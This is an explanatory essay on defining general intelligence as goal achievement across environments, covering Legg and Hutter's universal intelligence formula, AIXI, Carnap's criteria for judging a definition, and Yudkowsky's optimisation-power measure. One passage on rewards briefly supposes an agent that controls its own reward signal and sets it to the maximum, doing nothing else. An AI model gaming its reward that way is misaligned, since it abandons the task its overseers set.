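# Defining general intelligence as flexible goal pursuit, and whether the definition is too general to be useful

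## What the definition says, and four ways it could be too general

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never agreed on what intelligence is. Goal-based definitions call a system intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals across many environments. The best known comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted one concept for people, animals and machines, and they turned the sentence into an equation. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) still quotes it as the core of some 70 earlier definitions. Critics reply that the definition is too broad to be useful. That objection can mean several different things, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

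### Where the sentence comes from

Legg and Hutter based their definition on 71 earlier ones, which they gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Of these, 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard ones, described an ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". The psychologist D. K. Simonton wrote of "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments". Some of the AI researchers' definitions were even closer to Legg and Hutter's. D. Fogel called intelligent any system that "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments", which is very nearly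 the definition Legg and Hutter chose.

Legg and Hutter drew three common features from such statements. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts when goals and environments change. The definition combines these three features.

*Universal Intelligence* starts from ten definitions that Legg and Hutter chose for their similar perspective, so the agreement among the ten is weak evidence of agreement among experts. Other definitions fit less easily. Lewis Terman, who brought Binet's test to America, equated intelligence with abstract thinking; Legg and Hutter reply that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed", and they ask whether a library would then count as intelligent. A statement signed by 52 experts lists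 reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat such capacities as causes of success and leave them out of the definition, so intelligence becomes the effect of whatever capacities produce success, including any that humans lack. This choice matters most for what follows, because without a list of mental abilities the definition is not limited to minds.

### Agent, environment, goal and reward

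The agent is whatever receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, such as a game, a puzzle or the world. The goal is harder to convey, because an examiner cannot explain to a dog what it should try to do. Animal trainers solve this problem with food, and Legg and Hutter solve it with a reward, a number that reaches the agent with each observation and indicates how well it is doing. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible. What earns the reward differs between environments, so the goal in the everyday sense (win the game, solve the puzzle) is part of the environment, and giving an agent a new goal means putting it in a new environment. A known drawback of this method is that an agent may score poorly either because it is bad at the task or because it never worked out what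 the task was.

They illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they land the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action after each possible history of play. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. The best policy is therefore to guess 1 every round, which earns an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for always guessing 2.

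Now suppose the coins are loaded so that each lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads then come up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and one head only 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The player who always says 1 drops to 18 cents a round, while the one who always says 2 earns 81. A cleverer player would begin with 1, keep a tally, and switch to 2 once each coin seemed to be landing heads more than two times in three, the point at which 2 becomes the better guess. Over a long game, that player does nearly as well as anyone could with either pair of coins. But with fair coins alone, an observer could hardly tell the tally-keeper from the player who always says 1, since they make almost the same guesses. The observer has to change the environment to tell them apart, which is why the definition needs the phrase "a wide range of environments".

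### Why anyone wanted it so broad

Legg and Hutter hoped to compare humans, dogs, flies and robots, and even systems without bodies, such as chatbots. Tests designed for people are poorly suited to this. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so it is unclear what a score would mean for a machine that performs orders of magnitude better or worse. Memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence, but they are trivial for a computer. Animals are also hard to test. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a visual test may underestimate their ability to learn.

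IQ tests also depend on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of special routines for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human but not for a program, which could be built that way, get a respectable score, and be nearly useless at anything else.

There were also practical reasons for the definition. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), the same two researchers described what they wanted from machines as "a very general and flexible capacity to succeed", and said that their definition captured it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a reason related to control. If two agents in a shared environment have incompatible goals, the one with much more of this ability will typically get its way. This is true whether or not that agent resembles a human being, so a definition modelled on human test-takers could miss such an agent.

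### What would make such a definition useful

A definition of intelligence can't be shown to be correct the way a metal can be shown to be gold. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with "probability". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he proposed replacing a loose, everyday concept with an exact one and asking whether the replacement is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals. He called this explication and gave four criteria for judging the replacement: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) applied a version of these criteria to the debate about AI, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) later used them to compare six definitions of intelligence, including goal-based ones.

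Similarity means that the new concept should work in most of the cases where people used the old one. Biologists were right to stop classifying whales as fish, because the narrower class served their science better. Chen's example of a definition that departs too far from the old concept is intelligence as the time a subject needs to run 100 metres. This definition is easy to apply, but it has almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

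Exactness requires a definition's wording to keep the same meaning from case to case. Chen is wary of definitions that rely on words like "broad", "deep" and "complex", which readers can interpret as they please. The word "wide" in the 2007 definition seems open to the same objection, as does the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's similar definition, "achieving complex goals in complex environments". However, *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) credits Goertzel's version with a pragmatic, real-world emphasis that Hutter's all-encompassing design partly loses.

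For Carnap, a concept is fruitful if it appears in many laws, as temperature does. Since nobody can know in advance which laws a new concept will yield, Chen looks for two signs of fruitfulness: whether researchers can test for the thing without too much effort or expense, and whether subjects that do better on the test also tend to do better in similar situations outside it. Carnap ranked simplicity last, using it mainly to choose between concepts that did about equally well on the other criteria.

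All four requirements are matters of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses, and several replacements for one loose concept can coexist for different purposes. A definition may therefore serve a mathematician well and a regulator badly. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applies this view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. He asks what a concept of AGI would have to satisfy to settle public claims that AGI has arrived. Chen's working rule for intelligence is that a definition is inadequate if it falls badly short on any of the four requirements, which is a reasonable test of whether a definition is useful.

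### Four complaints under one name

Perhaps the most natural argument that the definition is too general is that it seems to cover things it should not. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees on mild days and freezing ones. Natural selection fits organisms to deserts and to the deep sea. A market keeps matching buyers with sellers through wars and bad harvests. All of these reach some result under varied conditions, but few people would call any of them intelligent. Chen gives living examples: viruses that infect several host species, tardigrades that survive freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders that vary their movements to suit the prey. Chen discusses the definition under the heading of adaptation to an environment, and a defender could answer that surviving a frost does not amount to achieving a goal. Legg and Hutter were aware of the problem, and remark that if success were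 measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

Here the definition departs from ordinary use, and several people have tried to bring it closer by adding a condition. In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) object that the 2007 definition does not require goals to be novel, and they would add that requirement. Chen considers counting only successes that rest on the subject's own beliefs and desires, which on most views would exclude the thermostat, but rejects the idea because it makes the definition less exact and harder to test.

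Another complaint is that any behaviour meets the definition once somebody picks a suitable goal. The player who says 2 in every round with fair coins is bad at winning money but flawless at achieving the goal of saying 2 in every round. The thermostat at least has a target that people can recognise, whereas a goal can be picked this way even for behaviour that is of no use to anyone. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, an intricate environment in which the reward stays at its maximum whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. A concept that everything satisfies supports no laws or predictions, so the definition would be less fruitful if the complaint holds. How widely the complaint applies depends on what counts as having a goal.

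Even when the goals are fixed, the definition does not rank two agents until somebody decides how much each environment counts. The coin players are an example. With fair coins, the player who always says 1 earns 50 cents a round and the player who always says 2 earns 25; with the loaded coins they earn 18 and 81. If the two games count equally, the second player leads by 53 cents to 34. If the fair coins make up four-fifths of the total, the first player leads by 44 to 36. Neither has changed policy, and the words "wide range" give no reason to prefer either set of weights. The environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and no uniform distribution over them exists. "Mathematically, we must weight some environments higher than others", write Legg and Hutter, whose formula gives simpler environments more weight. But what counts as simple depends on the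 computer used to measure the length of a program. According to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the right choice of computer can make any software agent optimal. If so, the formula is exact only after someone has chosen the computer, which the informal definition does not mention.

The remaining complaint is about measurement, and it would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights. An examiner would need to know how the agent does in every environment, and there are infinitely many. An agent might master a thousand games with loaded coins of every kind and then fail at the first game with dice. Chen points out that nobody can list all combinations of tasks and environments, so every test is a sample that may misrepresent the world outside it. The exact score is also impossible to compute because the weights rest on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of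 the shortest program that produces a given object, which no program can compute in general.

Legg and Hutter concede this and defend their definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a limited set of tests. Legg and Hutter argue against defining randomness as passing those tests, because someone could then construct a patterned sequence that passed. They would rather keep the strong definition and improve the tests. Under Chen's version of fruitfulness, however, it counts against a concept if it is impractical to test for. The practical test that Legg and Hutter sketch is a compromise between keeping the strong definition and making it testable. It would generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight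 its scores by the length of the program that describes the environment. They left building the test to future work.

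## Scoring an agent across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's formal definition gives every agent a single number, its universal intelligence, which they write Υ (the Greek capital upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. V corresponds to the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition, and the sum corresponds to the "wide range of environments". The weight has no counterpart in that definition and needs the most justification.

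### Expected reward

In the formula, an agent is a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on everything that has happened so far. The rule could be a program, a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, or a function that no computer can calculate. An environment is a similar rule that gives probabilities to the next observation and reward. Either rule may involve chance, so the agent's total reward can vary between runs. V is the average total reward over all possible runs, weighted by how likely each run is.

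An agent's total reward has to be measured over some period, and the choice of period can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round and another that spends 80 rounds trying things out, earning 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount future rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred away. But an agent with that factor hardly plans beyond 20 rounds, and any horizon is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Each choice of factor would also give a different definition of intelligence, and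 Legg and Hutter wanted a single one.

They admitted only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it offers a dollar every round, but a version that pays half a dollar for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on would obey it. Each environment then has its own time preference, and the sum covers all of them. V always lies between 0 and 1, so no environment can outweigh the others merely because its rewards are in larger units.

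Having the environment supply rewards looks less natural outside games. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, the pain arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets events and rewards the agent accordingly, but they include it in the environment for convenience. They would not give the agent control of this system, because a perfect agent could then set its own reward to the maximum and do nothing else, much as a person might take drugs.

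### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted the widest possible range of environments because they saw flexibility as one of the main things machines lacked. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A definition based only on performance at standard chess would not capture this difference.

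The widest range of environments would include every conceivable rule for producing observations and rewards. There are uncountably many such rules. Most have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them on a computer, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Legg and Hutter therefore include only computable environments, those for which a program can calculate the probabilities of what comes next. These environments can still involve chance, because the formula needs only the probabilities. For example, a very short program can give heads a probability of one half on each coin toss, even though no program can predict a particular series of tosses.

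The assumption that the real world belongs to this range seems fairly safe, and much safer than the choice of weights. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics, including those that govern quantum and chaotic systems, is uncomputable in this sense. Even if physicists found an exception, computable approximations would still be accurate in a huge range of situations, and an agent that did well in computable environments would probably cope.

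### Why simpler environments count for more

The environments cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter need a reason to favour some over others. They start from the agent's position. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and many are consistent with what it has seen so far. To act well, it must judge which of these are most likely, but it cannot do so from its observations alone. Legg and Hutter therefore use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

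IQ tests reward people for using Occam's razor. A typical question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. Nearly everyone says 10, following the rule 2k. But the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Both rules fit the data equally well, but examiners mark 10 as correct because its rule is much simpler. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor effectively is an important part of intelligent behaviour.

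They even suggest that failure can be better evidence of intelligence than success. Suppose a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says "Yes" gets the note, and one who says "No" loses it. By the 13th round any sensible player is saying "Yes" every time, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" in that round. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but few people would call that the more intelligent answer. The formula gives more weight to the ordinary game, in which "Yes" always wins the note, because it takes a shorter program than the game with the shooting. "Yes" is therefore the better policy overall.

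To put a number on simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of binary digits x, it is

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

where U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings allow no such shortcut. There are 2^n strings of n digits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. To extend the idea to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable ones in a list and take the complexity of each one's number. Roughly speaking, this is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment.

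Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, just as each extra bit of length halves the chance of producing a particular program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. That chance is 1 in 8 for a 3-bit program and 1 in 4,096 for a 12-bit program. Υ is then roughly the reward an agent could expect if coin tosses chose its environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a definition of this kind alongside the usual one and treats the two as equivalent. It also shows that every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some computable environments always give the maximum reward and others never give any.

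Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An intricate environment in which every policy is optimal is very easy, but it still gets little weight. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) allows that weighting environments by the complexity of their simplest good solution may have some merit. He still weights them by their own complexity because Occam's razor concerns which hypotheses are likely to be true, whether or not they matter to the agent's goals.

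The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the effort to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the definition's appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones, and they think people differ enormously in what they call simple. They add that machine learning researchers favoured simplicity for practical reasons related to computation and prediction beyond the training data.

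Part of the weighting is still justified despite this objection. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so weights with a finite total must on the whole shrink as programs get longer. But they need not halve with every bit, and this argument gives no reason to weight a 12-bit game at 1/4,096 instead of 1/40. Legg and Hutter's rule is a reasonable convention, and they acknowledge that changing the reference machine can still change agents' relative scores.

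### Why Deep Blue scores below a table learner

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a series of agents, beginning with one that acts at random. This agent collects reward in environments that give it regardless of what an agent does, but it never exploits a pattern, so its score is low. Only an agent that tried to minimise reward would score lower, and it would have to be very capable. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since inverting the rewards turns a reward minimiser into a maximiser.

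The next agent is a basic learner. It keeps a table of the observations it has seen and the actions it has tried, with statistics on the rewards that followed. When an observation recurs, it takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and a random action otherwise. It can't plan, and it keeps no record of the order of events. But it scores higher than the random agent because nearly every environment contains some pattern it can use. Legg and Hutter also place it above Deep Blue.

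To see how this happens, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 12 bits, and the last is chess. The values below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these rewards, and the rules of chess would take far more than 12 bits on any ordinary computer.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Deep Blue's reward | Table learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simple game | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 |
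| Second simple game | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 0.00024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.0002 | about 0.134 |

The learner's total is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.7 × 0.03125, which is about 550 times Deep Blue's. The learner could have matched Deep Blue by earning 0.002 in the first game and nothing in the second. A specialised machine would need to play about 550 games as complex as chess, all perfectly, to match the learner's total. If all three environments had equal weight, the learner would lead by only 1.6 to 1.

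Deep Blue therefore scores low both because chess carries little weight and because the machine fails at everything else. Legg and Hutter defend the ranking by pointing to the second reason. They set out to measure general intelligence, and they think a machine that can use basic patterns in many environments should rate above one that fails outside a very limited domain. An earlier wording of the definition, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005), made this more explicit by referring to an agent's "general ability to achieve goals".

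But the weights can produce the same ranking without any breadth. Legg describes an agent that can only learn to predict sequences of the form 0000… and 1111…. It is at least as narrow as Deep Blue and much less impressive, yet it scores higher because very short programs can generate its sequences. He admits that this ranking is counterintuitive. His defence is that such cases arise only with artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess can easily learn to predict a row of zeros. That is true of humans, but he and Hutter meant the definition for machines, many of which are artificial constructions of this kind.

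Legg wrote in 2008 that, from the perspective of universal intelligence, AI had gone backwards. Early researchers had built programs for simple reasoning and pattern matching, but later ones had moved to narrow systems for specific problems.

According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper that proposes different ways of comparing agents, an agent's performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cutoff depends on the reference machine, but some cutoff must exist because the weights have a finite total, so a finite set of environments carries nearly all of the weight.

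### Memory, foresight and AIXI

The table learner misses some very simple patterns. In one of Legg and Hutter's games, the agent can go up or down and gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the learner never relates an action to the previous one. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can discover the pattern, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

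That agent still considers only the next reward. In another game, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb the slide for none. After climbing, it always slides down in the next round and receives a much larger reward. Resting for the first two rounds gives a total reward of 3/64, while climbing and then sliding gives 16/64. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, and it ranks higher still.

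Legg and Hutter argue informally for these rankings, reasoning that each new agent can adapt to every pattern the previous one could use, and to others. This ignores the fact that a table with a longer memory has more entries and takes longer to fill, which matters because most of the reward in both games comes in the early rounds. They do say that with more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish which has the higher score.

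AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment, using the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as initial probabilities and adjusting them according to how well each environment predicted what has happened so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

A simplified version of the Two Coins Game illustrates AIXI's reasoning. Suppose the agent knows that the coins are either both fair or both loaded to land heads nine times in ten, and that the fair game takes a 3-bit program and the loaded one a 5-bit program (again, invented numbers). The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent starts with an 80% probability that the coins are fair. The chance of one head is then about 44% and the chance of two is 36%, so it guesses one head. Suppose both coins land heads, which is more than three times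 as likely with the loaded coins. The probability that the coins are fair falls to 55%. The chance of two heads is now 50% and the chance of one is 36%, so the agent switches its guess to two after a single round. It doesn't need to plan here because its guesses don't affect the coins. In most environments, AIXI would also have to consider how each action changes what it can learn and the rewards it can get later.

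No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI. This isn't an independent check on the formula, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. They also cited a more telling result, a proof that AIXI comes to act optimally in any environment where a general agent can. From this they concluded that agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful and general.

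Later work weakened that support. Leike and Hutter found that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the reference machine, because AIXI may not explore enough to correct its initial assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen, and notes that making it explore more can reduce the problem.

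Theorists still use AIXI as a reference point. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as a clean description of general intelligence and extends it to goals other than reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

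### What Legg and Hutter concede

The main acknowledged drawback is that K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, cannot be computed. To be sure of having the shortest program, one would have to run all the shorter ones and see what they print. Some of those never stop, and there is no general method for telling which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this problem, known as the halting problem. A search may keep finding shorter programs, but in general nobody can know that the latest is the shortest.

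The formula is a definition, not a test, and is useful for analysing the concept and comparing mathematically specified agents, such as the table learner. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to make the measure computable, likewise calls the original unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter cannot even place humans on their scale. People should spot the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might compare well with a person.

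AIXI is uncomputable, so its high score does not show that any machine could come close. Legg and Hutter also concede that a proven limit on the scores of all computable agents would suggest that their definition is "perhaps too broad in its scope". They knew of no such result. A critic had cited the No Free Lunch theorem, but it assumes that all environments have equal weight, whereas their definition gives simpler environments more weight.

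Leike and Hutter proved that, for a version of the score that discounts future rewards, computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, so there is no lower ceiling on what they can achieve. Their proof uses an agent that has memorised what AIXI would do in the first k rounds and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If k is large enough, rewards after that hardly affect the score. But the proof does not help anyone build such an agent, since no general procedure exists for working out AIXI's choices.

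*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* and Legg's later thesis show that a computable program able to learn to predict every binary sequence up to some level of complexity must be roughly that complex or more. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time. Generating this sequence takes little more than a copy of the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself. Legg expected such limits to carry over to agents in general, because prediction is central to what they do. AIXI has a short mathematical description, but a very general computable agent would have to be complicated.

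### Why only behaviour counts

The formula does not depend on what goes on inside an agent. Some researchers with similar definitions disagreed with this choice. R. R. Gudwin, for example, described intelligent systems as ones that work well in many environments, but thought that tests should also examine their structure and algorithms. Legg and Hutter answer that if an agent performs well across a wide range of environments, it does not matter whether it looks intelligent on the inside. They accept that an impossibly large look-up table with the same behaviour would get the same score.

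Several earlier definitions required an intelligent system to make good use of limited time or computing power. Legg and Hutter leave out this requirement, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. An agent's score depends partly on how quickly it learns from experience, but not on how much computation it uses.

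The philosopher John Searle objected that a system might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves an agent's performance in any well-defined environment, Υ already reflects it, because Υ sums over performance in all such environments. If understanding never affects performance, they argue, it is irrelevant to people who want to build powerful and flexible machines. They apply the same argument to consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. They expect creativity, suitably defined, to significantly affect performance.

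A harder case is intelligence that does not show in behaviour. Legg gives the examples of someone thinking quietly in a dark room, the physicist Stephen Hawking without his wheelchair and speech computer, and a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He responds that calling an agent intelligent means it would behave intelligently in some reasonable set-up, which for the child might involve a bribe. This is sensible, but someone has to judge which set-ups are reasonable, because the formula does not specify them.

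Legg answers critics who say that the definition departs from the everyday meaning of intelligence with a story about the astronomer Simon Newcomb, a prominent sceptic about heavier-than-air flight. By Legg's account, Newcomb eventually accepted that aeroplanes moved through the air at great speed but refused to call it flying, while everyone else broadened the word to include what aeroplanes do.

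The case for ignoring an agent's inner workings is strongest for the ideal score, Υ, which already includes performance in every computable environment. Knowing how the agent works could not improve on that score. But for an examiner who has watched the agent in only fifty environments, whether it learns or recites stored answers is good evidence about how it will do in the fifty-first.

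## Intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that computes for a billion years before each move can score as high as one that computes for a second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a definition that would separate the two. At the end of *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which MIRI later adopted as its working definition. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, started from Legg and Hutter's definition and changed it to account for resource use. If two agents are equally able to get what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. He shortened this to "optimization power divided by resources used".

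### Why each word is there

Yudkowsky wanted to define intelligence by what it does, without reference to how humans do it. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he imagines the Wright brothers relying on a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon, and thinks IQ tests would be just as narrow a guide to machines. He uses "optimisation" to mean steering events towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, whatever those are. This excludes regularities that we can describe just as well without mentioning a goal, such as a coin always landing heads.

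"Cross-domain" excludes skill at only one kind of problem, such as Deep Blue's skill at chess. In a later essay, *General intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, but a human who looks at both can imagine a dam reinforced with honeycomb.

The efficiency condition matters mainly for natural selection, which fairly easily meets the other two conditions, optimising and working across domains. Natural selection produced wings, eyes and immune systems, so it works in more than one domain. But it took 3.85 billion years and an enormous number of failed organisms. Yudkowsky guesses that human engineers given the same time and 10^44 experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology's. Nobody can check this, but engineers almost certainly need fewer trials. Efficiency comes in degrees, so the condition ranks natural selection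 very low without excluding it. That is still a better reply to the complaint about natural selection than arguing over whether it has goals.

### Counting optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and a count of them. It compares the total with the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

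With eight possible outcomes, the second best scores log₂(8 ÷ 2), or 2 bits. The best scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. The measure uses only the order of preference because utilities, the numbers that theorists attach to preferences, have no fixed scale. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so comparing two minds by their average utility would be meaningless.

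A lock with 20 switches, each either up or down, opens in only one of 2^20 (1,048,576) possible settings, so opening it is worth 20 bits. A solver who sets the switches at random each time needs about a million tries on average. A solver who already knows the right position of ten switches needs at most 1,024 tries to find the other ten. Both achieve the same 20 bits and differ only in the number of tries, which is why the definition needs the word "efficient".

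Bits measure how rare a success is, but rare successes are not always hard to achieve. A reader named Toby illustrated this in a reply to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* with two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, neighbouring digits must match. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but the task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

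Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be the harder of the two for a solver that submitted random strings to a black box and received only yes or no in reply. He would build the human notion of an impressive solution on top of the bits, partly by asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that the bits alone describe how hard a problem is only for a solver that guesses at random.

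The number of bits also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, replaces the count of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default. Opening the lock then counts as 20 bits only if its switches would otherwise be set at random. If the last user leaves it open one day in four, an open lock counts as 2 bits. A reader of the review objected that an agent could press one button to bring about the best possible world or another to get a taco, with the same effort but enormously different numbers of bits. The reader also argued that finding the right default probabilities is most of the problem, because they already reflect what is easy and what is hard.

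Using only the order of preference also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reintroduces utilities by measuring each outcome against the worst one, but then anyone can lower the score as much as they like by adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening. The review leaves the search for a satisfactory measure open.

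Measuring optimisation also requires knowing what the agent prefers. Any particular run of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so it would count as 30 bits of optimisation if a mind had wanted exactly that run. Yudkowsky therefore attributes a goal to something only if doing so shortens the whole description of events. Specifying the run takes 30 bits, so attributing that goal makes the description no shorter. Vanessa Kosoy's later, related measure also penalises complex goals.

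### Dividing by resources

If tries are the resource, the formula compares the two people at the lock well enough. The blind sampler gets about 0.00002 bits per try and the informed solver about 0.02, a thousand times as much. But taken literally, the formula favours agents with easy goals. Suppose a third person wants only the first switch to be up and sets it at random. That goal is worth 1 bit and takes two tries on average, so this person gets 0.5 bits per try and would count as about 25 times as intelligent as the informed solver.

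Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem. He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion arithmetic operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios of bits to operations are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. An 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, so a blind sampler would need about a trillion times as many tries to hit it, whereas the second mind needed only twice the computing. If the 80 bits came from two unrelated 40-bit problems, needing twice the computing would be unremarkable, but the ratio would be the same.

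He admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", meant to tell people to pay attention to resources. He also accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs of minds would then have no ranking, which could happen when one needs more memory and the other needs more time.

The economist Robin Hanson had pushed him towards this admission. Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense and suggested a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs and features, and so shows how much the output rises when a single input does. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help with minds. Economists can add up unlike things by using market prices, but those prices depend on the people who set them, and "a society with stupid hedge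 funds ends up with stupid valuations". If a mind would give up one unit of memory only for two units of processing, an observer cannot tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is half as good at using its processor. Hanson thought that grouping and measuring the inputs would be even harder without a market's help, and both men were probably right.

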